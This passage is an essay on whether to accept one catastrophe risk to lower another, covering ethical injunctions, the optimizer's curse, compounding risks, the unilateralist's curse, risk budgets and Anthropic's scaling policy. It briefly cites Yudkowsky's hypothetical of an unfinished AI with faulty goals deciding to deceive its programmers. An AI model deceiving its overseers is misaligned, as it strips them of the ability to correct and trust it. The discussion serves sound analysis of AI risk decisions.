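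Another British philosopher, Bernard Williams, objected that people can't firmly hold a principle they regard as merely useful. But they seem to come close. A recovering gambler can believe that one small bet would probably do no harm and still never bet, because he knows what usually happens once he starts making exceptions.

It is unclear which level suits a risk-for-risk trade. Such decisions are rare and important, and there is often time to think about them, which favours critical thinking. But the people making them often want a particular answer and have no record of similar decisions to learn from.

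### Why an apparent exception is probably a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests an evolutionary reason for distrusting such decisions in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). People who seize power often sincerely believe that they will use it for everyone's good, and then use it for themselves. If this helped their ancestors to have more children, evolution would have favoured the sincere belief along with the selfish behaviour. A person's feeling that the group would benefit is then poor evidence that it would. He proposes a rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe, because the tribe does better if people follow it. Like Hare, he considers this a form of consequentialism, applied to the choice of rules rather than to individual acts.

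Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "ethical injunction" for a rule against doing something even when it seems right. One example in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case in which the murder is right. The mistake may come from bias, or from failing to account for something that occasionally makes a usually successful action go disastrously wrong.

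Some made-up numbers show how a fairly careful person could still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose that 1,000 people each consider a terrible act, and that it would really be justified for only one of them. People recognise a justified case 90% of the time, and wrongly see a justification in 2% of the other cases. About 20 people will then conclude wrongly that they should act, against an average of 0.9 who conclude it correctly. The probability that the act is justified, given that someone has concluded that it is, comes to

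0.9 / (0.9 + 19.98) ≈ 4.3%

The case for the rule depends on how large the mistakes are as well as how often people make them. Even when people are wrong 96% of the time, they would do better on average by trusting their conclusions if a justified act did more than about 22 times as much good as an unjustified one did harm.

Risk-for-risk trades are probably less lopsided. Suppose people propose 1,000 of them, and 100 are as good as the running example, which lowers the total risk by 0.51 percentage points. The other 900 add the same 0.3% risk but bring no benefit, so each raises the total by 0.24 points. If decision-makers accept 80% of the good trades and 20% of the bad ones, they accept 80 good trades and 180 bad ones. An accepted trade then raises the risk by about 0.01 points on average, so refusing them all would be slightly better. But if they accepted only 10% of the bad trades, an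 accepted trade would lower the risk by about 0.11 points on average, and a ban would do harm. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

One objection is that people could include their own error rate in the calculation. Someone who knew they accepted 20% of bad trades could work out without a rule that refusing was better. Yudkowsky anticipates this and replies that the same biased mind would make the correction. In the example, managers who thought they accepted only 2% of bad trades would be 82% confident in each trade they accepted, when they should be 31% confident.

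He compares this to an unfinished AI whose programmers have made a mistake in its goals. If the AI decides to deceive them, he wants it to shut down automatically, without first considering whether it should, because the faulty goals would also influence that decision. He advises people against waiting until they are strongly tempted before asking whether they are wiser than their principles. He also says that the people he has seen make excuses for breaking a rule always want to loosen it rather than tighten it.

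This last observation comes only from his own experience, and he doesn't claim that the argument supports rules without exceptions. He says he is not sure he can endorse an injunction that would bind people whatever they knew.

### Choosing the action that looks best

Selection can make an estimate too optimistic even if nobody is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who chooses between three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 units.

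The overestimate grows with the number of options:

| Number of worthless options | Average overestimate of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two units.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The best option's estimate is right on average, and the best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the option's true value.

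The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the person picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the overestimate drops to 0.07. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.

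Psychology may make this worse. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment in which people looked at details of recent home sales and picked the house they thought had sold for the most. They overestimated its price by more than people who were assigned a single house at random. In a later experiment, people overestimated the prices of the houses they would choose even before choosing them.

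None of this necessarily makes the choice itself bad. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the curse is in the naive estimate of the result, which is too optimistic. If someone must choose among three equally uncertain options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

A risk-for-risk trade is different because doing nothing is also an option. Suppose a company considers ten projects, none of which changes the total risk, and its estimates of the change are typically off by a third of a percentage point. On average, the project that looks best will seem to lower the total risk by 1.54 × ⅓ ≈ 0.51 points, which is the whole benefit in the running example. Anyone who sees only the winning proposal should ask how many others the company considered.

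Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people knew about such options beforehand. If the options truly vary around their average by τ and the estimate typically errs by σ, then

corrected estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average)

Suppose the average project has no effect, and the true effects vary by about 0.3 points. One project has an estimated benefit of 0.51 points, with a typical error of 1 point. Another has an estimated benefit of 0.2 points, with a typical error of 0.1. The corrected estimates are 0.04 and 0.18 points, so the second project is better.

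Correcting the estimate towards an average of zero never turns a benefit into a harm. But if the average project raised the total risk by 0.1 points, the corrected estimate for the uncertain project would be a harm of 0.05 points. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the averages and error sizes for this method. There are few past cases of actions that might have caused a catastrophe, and people will disagree about which ones to include.

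### Evidence that simple rules can win

Researchers can use investing to test simple rules against careful optimisation. Investors who follow the standard theory, developed by the economist Harry Markowitz, divide their money to get the best balance of return and risk. To do this, they have to estimate each asset's average return and how the assets move together. The simplest alternative, which economists call the 1/N rule, is to divide the money equally between all N assets. This requires no estimates.

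DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 models on seven sets of market data. Economists had designed several of the models to cope with estimation error. Each model used only a stretch of past returns to estimate its inputs and choose a portfolio, then earned that portfolio's return over the following month. The stretch of data then moved forward by a month and the process repeated.

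*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* found that none of 14 models was consistently better than dividing money equally among the assets on any of three measures: return for the amount of risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading required. The gain from choosing the ideal portfolio was smaller than the loss from errors in estimating it. With 25 assets, the standard method would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division, while investors often use five or ten years.

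Other researchers have challenged the result. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed it on the use of short stretches of recent data, which often lead to implausible estimates of future returns. They found that the optimised portfolios usually did better with longer-term data or even very simple assumptions about returns. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

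Bowei Li tested 13 methods that earlier researchers had said could beat equal division. In 6,000 datasets sampled from American stocks, none did so consistently, and they were significantly better in at most 10% of the datasets. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* recommends a middle course that uses how much each asset's price varies but ignores how the assets move together, which is harder to estimate.

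So the result depends on how good the estimates are, and estimates of small probabilities of catastrophe are usually poor. But portfolio research can't show which simple rule to use for risk-for-risk trades, since refusing them all and accepting any that seem to lower the total risk are both simple rules. Equal division also spreads investors' money so that one bad estimate can't ruin them, whereas refusing a trade leaves everyone exposed to the full baseline risk. And investors can compare rules over hundreds of months, but nobody can repeat a century to test which rule best avoids extinction.

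### What a rule can get wrong

A fixed rule will sometimes forbid an action that would make everyone safer. If the running example's numbers are right, refusing lowers the chance of survival by half a percentage point. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called obeying a rule when breaking it would clearly be better "rule worship". A defender of rules can accept that loss because the rule prevents more frequent mistakes. This is a good reply if the person deciding knows nothing that distinguishes the case from those where breaking the rule would be a mistake, but it is less convincing if several independent teams have checked the case.

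Yudkowsky tells a wartime story that is awkward for his own rule. In 1944 the Norwegian resistance fighter Knut Haukelid boarded a ferry to sink it because it carried heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. The watchman discovered him and his companions, believed they were hiding from the Gestapo, and agreed to say nothing. Haukelid considered warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank and 18 people died. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he can't bring himself to criticise the decision.

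Precautionary rules can also be contradictory. The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Stronger versions require people to avoid an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including precautions. Banning a new drug may lead to deaths that the drug would have prevented, so the principle rules out both approving and banning it. He thought the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some dangers, and they notice the risks of new technologies more than familiar ones. In the running example, acting and refusing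 both leave a large risk of catastrophe, so a strong version rules out both. The mild version might support acting if the action counts as a measure against the dangers in scenario B.

Defenders have narrowed the principle in response. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only when there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the options they would be giving up could have unacceptable outcomes. Sunstein himself supported a narrower principle against catastrophes, as long as people also consider the dangers of the precautions. These versions avoid the contradiction, but both have limits. Gardiner's gives little guidance when every option could end in catastrophe, and Sunstein's requires the comparison of risks that the fixed rule was meant to replace.

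People can also manipulate what a rule covers. A developer can call a dangerous project a test or say it is defensive. Disputes over scope needn't involve bad faith. In 2021 Anthony Fauci told the US Senate that the National Institutes of Health had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while critics such as the biologist Richard Ebright said that it had, but they were applying different definitions to the same experiments. Still, a calculation is at least as easy to manipulate. In the running example, changing the estimated risk in B by two points removes almost all of the benefit, and an outsider may find that change harder to spot than a misleading label.

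Finally, people learned most moral rules from ordinary life, where they could see over many generations what happened to those who broke them. Nobody has that experience with extinction. Hare thought that everyday principles might fail in unusual cases, because people had chosen them for the usual ones. Yudkowsky concludes nearly the opposite. He thinks the modern world calls for stricter principles than the ones he grew up with, because a model of an unfamiliar case is more likely to leave something out.

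Whether a rule should favor action or restraint depends on which mistake the decision-maker is likely to make. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that exaggerate the harm their actions do to others, and would hardly dare to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. They would need a rule that pushed them to act. Some human institutions may be a little overcautious in the same way. A drug regulator that approves a deadly drug faces a scandal, while few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. A rule against accepting one risk to reduce another is a sensible correction for a company that would profit from acting, but it could make an overcautious regulator's mistakes worse.

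### When the odds already look hopeless

Yudkowsky thought that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, but in "Death with Dignity", an essay he published on 1 April 2022, he rejected the argument that people facing near-certain doom have nothing to lose and so may break rules and gamble desperately. He proposed that people measure their work by how much it raises humanity's odds of survival, however low those odds are, and count each doubling of the odds as one unit of dignity.

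Yudkowsky objects that people justify gambles by assuming something unlikely, on the grounds that everyone will die if it is false. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they do the same thing again. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a thousand. Yudkowsky thinks survival is more likely to come from unexpected good luck, which only people who have kept their resources and an accurate view of the situation could use. Desperate schemes use up those resources, and he thinks they are usually harmful in themselves.

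The formula for the trade supports part of this. Suppose the chance of survival is only 1%, and a gamble has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The gamble removes 5% of whatever chance there is, just as it would in a safer world, so it is worth taking only if it raises the chance of surviving everything else from 1% to more than about 1.053%. A gamble that raised it to 1.1% would be worth taking, because the total chance of survival would be 1.045%. But if its supporters had overestimated the increase by a factor of two, the total would be just under 1%, which is worse than not gambling.

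Yudkowsky would discount such schemes even more heavily. In a field this complicated and untested, he would give a plan about a 50% chance of working if it seemed certain to him, and almost no chance if it seemed 40% likely to work. These numbers are rules of thumb without data behind them. He also suggests that he might make an exception to the rule and do something extreme if it would really save the world, but he doesn't believe that any such option exists.

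*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* treats the essay mainly as a response to despair, because people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, prefers to compare the situation to a card game, where a player who is far behind should work out which unlikely draws could still win and prepare for them. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy with a more motivating name, and also warns against betting everything on one clever scheme. But a card player knows what is in her deck, while someone planning for AI may be preparing for a lucky development that isn't possible.

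### Between the rule and the calculation

One compromise is to require a safety margin, so that people act only if the benefit is several times the risk. Engineers do this routinely. Aircraft structures, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In the running example, the gain of 0.75 percentage points is about 3.1 times the 0.24 points that the added risk takes away. Requiring a margin of m is the same as dividing the break-even risk by m:

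| Required margin | Largest acceptable added risk | Decision at an added risk of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93% | Accept |
| 3 times | 0.31% | Accept, barely |
| 5 times | 0.19% | Refuse |
| 10 times | 0.09% | Refuse |

A margin works well against moderate errors and the optimizer's curse. With the ten worthless projects above, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one will seem to lower the total risk by 0.51 points or more, but only about a 1% chance that one will seem to lower it by a full point.

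A safety margin may not cover large errors. Aircraft engineers can use a factor of 1.5 because they test wings to the breaking point. The Space Shuttle's managers underestimated the risk of a flight by a factor of more than a thousand, and a tenfold margin would not have made up for that. For a trade that nobody can test, a margin of three seems too small. If so, the running example should fail.

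Outside review can catch errors that a margin would miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed trades, the people deciding accept 80 good ones and 180 bad ones. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates must also approve each trade, 64 good ones and 36 bad ones remain. An approved trade then lowers the risk by about 0.24 points on average instead of slightly raising it, but the reviewer wrongly rejects 16 good trades.

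The benefit depends heavily on the reviewer's independence. If the reviewer relied on the company's data and approved 60% of the bad trades that reached them, the average improvement would drop to about 0.04 points. In the running example, a reviewer should therefore estimate the cut in B independently, not just check the company's arithmetic. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the project and should have nothing to gain if it goes ahead.

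People can also agree on exceptions before anyone has a particular project to defend. For example, they could ban any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, unless outside experts find that the added risk is below a third of the break-even risk and that no safer action would achieve much of the same benefit. The running example just meets the risk condition, with an added risk of 0.3% against a limit of 0.31%. But if a safe alternative could cut B by two-thirds as much, the limit would fall to about 0.1% and the ban would apply.

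Allowing exceptions can also weaken the trust that a rule depends on. *Ethical injunction*, a wiki page on LessWrong, gives the example of a priest who hears a confession from someone planning a murder. If priests were known to warn the police, people planning murders wouldn't confess, and priests would never get the chance to warn anyone or talk them out of it, even though warning the police seems obviously right in the single case. Similarly, countries may agree to stop a dangerous type of research only because they trust one another to stop. If the agreement allows a country to resume whenever it feels threatened, the others have less reason to hold back.

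An exception should therefore depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as a published test result or a vote by a named panel. An exception for any action that lowers the total risk would defeat the rule's purpose, because nearly everyone who wants to use it will already have a calculation showing that their action qualifies.

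## Adding up repeated risks and the risks others take

An exception that holds up for one action can still be ruinous as a policy. Someone who takes a 0.3% risk of catastrophe once will probably get away with it. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 100 of them is

0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

which leaves about a 26% chance of catastrophe. After 231 of them, catastrophe is more likely than not.

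### When repetition still makes sense

In the running example, the 0.3% bought a cut in scenario B's risk from 50% to 47%. Whether to act again depends on what the next action would buy. This is the total risk of catastrophe under three different assumptions:

| Number of actions | Later actions achieve nothing new | Each removes 6% of the risk left in B | Each takes another 3 points off B |
|---|---|---|---|
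| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 20.2% | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| 16 | 23.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 40.2% | 31.5% | 31.5% |

If the reductions overlap completely, four actions leave the world worse off than none. This could happen if four laboratories ran the same dangerous experiment to learn the same thing.

If each action removes 6% of the remaining risk, each one helps less than the one before, and the 17th is the last worth taking. Its benefit is about 0.28 percentage points and its harm about 0.26. Even if the reductions don't overlap, the 17th action brings the risk in B to zero, and any further action only does harm. Anyone repeating a trade should therefore recalculate the break-even risk each time instead of relying on the benefit of the first action.

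### The Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on AI safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson wrote a blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, in which he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He was thinking of an AI that could prove the deepest theorems in mathematics, find the quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness. He confessed that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 2%.

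Häggström presents the 2% as a risk accepted in return for protection from other dangers, but Aaronson defined it as a risk accepted in return for knowledge. The argument about protection is clearer in Aaronson's next post on the subject, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* There he explained that the 2% was the risk he would tolerate, though some readers had taken it for a forecast. He then forecast a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a chance about the same or higher that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He also thought that the risk of an existential catastrophe this century had been far above 2% even before AI. On those figures, AI's expected effect on humanity's survival is close to neutral, and he favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

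Häggström mainly objects to using the 2% figure as a limit for each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he says, our species would more likely be extinct than alive. Thirty-five independent risks of 2%, for example, combine to a risk of about 51%. Keeping the total risk from all 35 releases at 2% would require limiting each one to about 0.06%.

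The risks may not be independent, though. If there is a 2% chance that all AI models of a certain type are deadly and a 98% chance that they are all harmless, the first release carries the whole 2% risk and the other 34 add none. The total is probably between 2% and 51%. I expect it to be well above 2%, because developers keep making the models more capable, and surviving a weak model is poor evidence that a strong one is safe. Aaronson's definition avoids this problem because humanity can learn the answers to its greatest questions only once, so his 2% makes sense as a total for the whole development of AI.

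### Accepting 1% a year to avoid delay

People can also accept risk repeatedly because they are in a hurry. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, one participant considered people who care only about those alive today. A little under 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people with this view might slow AI down only if each year of delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The participant argued that anyone who consistently acted on this would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster development. A 1% annual risk compounds to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

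Another participant replied that people would not have to keep taking such risks. People who wanted as many of today's population as possible to live past 1,000 would not take a series of risks that would probably kill everyone, unless getting the risk below about 50% required a delay of more than 30 years. AI may also be the only big choice of this kind, in which case there would be no further trades to make. The participant thought that even the 1% standard would justify a delay of about ten years before building AI far beyond human ability, but saw only about a 7% chance that the world would respond anywhere near that strongly.

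The reply seems right about the 63%, which requires a separate gamble every year for a century. But the 1% standard can be reckless even if people apply it only once. Suppose the risk from launching AI is 40% and falls by 0.9 percentage points a year. The standard favours launching immediately because each year of waiting reduces the risk by less than one point, even though waiting 45 years would eliminate it. That single launch carries about as much risk as taking a 1% risk every year for 50 years.

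### Double or nothing

Someone who is in no hurry can face the same problem by maximising expected value. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a version of this problem with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing.

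Bankman-Fried checked that the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise humanity might have colonised the second one anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that these were the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

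A single play is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, slightly more than the one Earth at stake. Further plays look like this:

| Plays | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

The average payoff rises with every play, so someone who maximises it never has a reason to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, so the policy as a whole is worth nothing even though each play looks like an improvement. Bankman-Fried knowingly accepted this, which is consistent, but I suspect most people would take it as a reason to doubt risk neutrality.

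Accepting the 49% risk in Cowen's game makes no one safer, so the game is not a risk-for-risk trade, and risk aversion matters. Someone who follows Buchak's rule with R(p) = p² would value one play at only 0.51² × 2 ≈ 0.52 Earths and would refuse the first round.

### The Kelly rule

A gambler who wants to stay in the game stakes only part of her money. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much in 1956. Suppose she has a probability p of winning an even-money bet, and stakes a fraction f of what she has. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The logarithm of her wealth then grows on average by

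p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

per bet, which is highest when f = 2p − 1. At 51% odds she should stake 2% of her money each time. If she stakes everything, one loss ends the game, and the formula gives minus infinity.

The blogger Scott Alexander used this rule against Aaronson, who had compared opponents of AI to the activists who fought nuclear power. Aaronson thought those activists had left the world burning more fossil fuel. Alexander agreed that technology is usually a great bet, but he argued that nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. Ten such bets at even odds would destroy the world in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

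Several of his readers objected. One pointed out that a gambler who values each extra dollar as much as the last should stake all her money, because the Kelly rule maximises expected value only for people who value wealth by its logarithm. Still, over enough rounds, a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. That long-run advantage has little bearing on a choice that people face only once.

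Another reader thought the Kelly rule supported AI research if developers worked on one system at a time and slowed down when something went wrong. This is sensible as long as each step can only do limited damage. A third reader argued that refusing to develop a technology also risks everything. That seems overstated for most technologies, but it applies in a world with a 20% baseline risk. Acting and refusing then both score minus infinity, so the Kelly rule, like maximin, can't rank them.

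### When any one of several parties can act alone

So far one decision-maker has taken all the risks. When several parties can each take the same action, one can go ahead after the others decide against it, which is a problem even if each is careful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour and cools the planet.

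Suppose that an action would do harm, and that each party has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. One party holds back with probability 1 − p. If there are N parties and their mistakes are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five parties and p = 10%, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 parties it is 88%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the most optimistic party decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or has estimates biased towards action.

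The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this kind of trade between risks. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. It may be too early to say whether speaking up was a mistake. But other scientists were probably in a position to reveal the same thing, and any one of them could have done so alone.

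### Comparing the remedies

The parties can often solve this problem by sharing their evidence and discussing it. But they may not know who else could act, and in a case like Rotblat's the information itself is dangerous. People can also still disagree after seeing all the same evidence.

A party can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Before acting, it should assume that its own estimate is the highest and ask what the action is probably worth in that case. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, actions are worth zero on average, and both their true values and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. If only one person can act, she should do so if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. In practice, people rarely know how many others could act or how large the errors tend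 to be.

The third approach is to let people believe what they like but have them defer to a group when they act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. A majority vote does better. Here are the results for five parties, if each has a 10% chance of misjudging an action in either direction:

| Who decides | A harmful action goes ahead | A good action doesn't |
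|---|---|---|
| Any one party can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One party chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row shows the curse in reverse, since any one party can block a good action by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Voting doesn't help if the parties all make the same mistake. If all five rely on the same flawed report, a harmful action has a 10% chance of going ahead under any of the rules.

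Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to act leaves out millions of people whom the result would affect. It may also favour action, because anyone who thought the project a bad idea probably never acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among companies that build advanced AI would have this problem. However, Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

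Deference has worked at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. But this involved one profession in one country, and the scientists who had to hold back knew one another.

The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much progress has come from people who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on leaking them among the officials with access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and don't need more. Bostrom and colleagues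 reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also say that the curse could be real even if it had done good overall by offsetting too much deference to authority.

A commenter on the critical post noted that the unilateralist's curse rests on the assumption that everyone wants the common good. That is doubtful for Ellsberg's colleagues, some of whom had their own reasons to keep the papers secret. More importantly, the world would have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong, so I don't think we can learn much from his example about actions that could end in catastrophe. Another commenter's advice to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" seems about right for such actions.

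### A shared risk budget

Several parties can together raise the total risk even when none of them has misjudged anything. If four countries each take the running example's action, B may fall only as much as it would if one of them had acted. Each country may have calculated correctly that acting alone would lower the risk, but in that case the total rises above 20%.

Limiting each party's marginal risk doesn't solve this, because the risks still add up. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, points out that if ten AI companies each add a 1% risk of catastrophe in a month, the total rises by about 10 percentage points. If those risks were independent, a year at this rate would bring the total to 70%. The limit therefore has to apply to everyone's actions together, as a risk budget that sets one total for a given period and counts every risky action against it.

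*risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world* proposes a tradeable version, modelled on carbon emissions permits. Everyone alive gets a risk budget of 10⁻¹⁵, and anyone planning a dangerous experiment has to buy enough of it from others. A seller must also allow for the chance that the buyer breaks the terms. The proposal also covers AI systems that build their own successors. If each system passes half of its budget to the next, the total risk from an endless chain of them can stay finite, because the risks shrink as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but each generation needs more safety work than the one before.

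A budget of 10⁻¹⁵ per person comes to about seven or eight in a million for the whole world. The running example's 0.3% is several hundred times that, even though the action makes catastrophe less likely. So a budget that counts only added risks has the same flaw as a fixed ceiling. Giving credit for reductions would fix that, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate them, as sellers of carbon offsets have often done.

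Commenters found other weaknesses. Nobody can measure a probability of 10⁻¹². The proposal's author answered that upper bounds would be enough, but bounds depend on models. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had Nobel laureates and calculated its risks carefully, but it still collapsed. People may even take more risk when the numbers look precise.

One critic argued that a risk budget should refill whenever people survive, because a player who survives a round of Russian roulette has a whole future again and has lost nothing. That is true for someone deciding what to do next, but someone choosing a policy beforehand has to count every round. A budget that refills after each success limits only the risk of each action, so 35 releases at 2% each can still add up to a 51% risk.

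Someone would also have to manage the risk budget. If each country managed its own, the problem of many separate limits would return among countries, and Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about leaving decisions to national laws. A market would let whoever could pay most take the risk, so a company with a profitable product might outbid a laboratory whose work would save more lives. An international body could instead choose the actions that improve safety most. With a budget of 1% for a decade, it could approve three actions at 0.3% each and would have to turn down the rest. But countries that refused to join could take as much risk as they liked, and if applicants reported only a third of their true risk, the three approved actions would carry a total risk of 2.7%.

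Sharing the cost of accidents might make applicants more honest. A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, would make all the leading AI companies pay if one of them caused more damage than it could cover, with the riskiest companies paying the largest shares. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others. This could help with disasters that courts and companies survive, but not with extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or be paid.

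## A full assessment: an AI company that accepts risk to make the outcome safer

Some people who think that AI could kill everyone are building it anyway. Their usual reason is that less careful people would build it without them, so the world is safer with a careful company among the leading developers. This is a risk-for-risk trade in which the company adds a risk of its own in order to lower the risk from its rivals. (When Anthropic writes of catastrophic risk, it also includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is broader than catastrophe as defined here.)

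### The careful developer's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has compared the situation to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners. A careful developer may set off a mine if it moves too fast, but moving too slowly may leave the lead to somebody who isn't looking for mines. He has also warned that developers will find it easy to believe their own systems are safer than everyone else's.

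80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, contains Karnofsky's fullest defence of working at such a company. He thinks many people in the industry don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, so he rejects the common assumption that every AI company would like to slow down but can't do it alone. He expects these people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance.

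He sees three ways for a leading company to lower the risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible, which pressures rivals to improve, and use its own models to gather evidence about the danger. He rated humanity's handling of AI at close to zero out of ten, gave roughly even odds of a good outcome, and said that the risk can't become really low without government policy. His wife co-founded the company and is its president, so he has a large financial interest in it. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check his numbers.

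A company that is safer than its rivals still adds risk by joining them if they carry on exactly as before. For the argument to work, the company has to make their AI less dangerous, or build advanced AI before they do and prevent them from doing harm. It also must not make them more reckless by competing with them, a condition that defenders of the argument discuss much less.

### What Anthropic promises about pausing

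Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes it as committing the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same passage.

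The company still promises to delay in some situations. They concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
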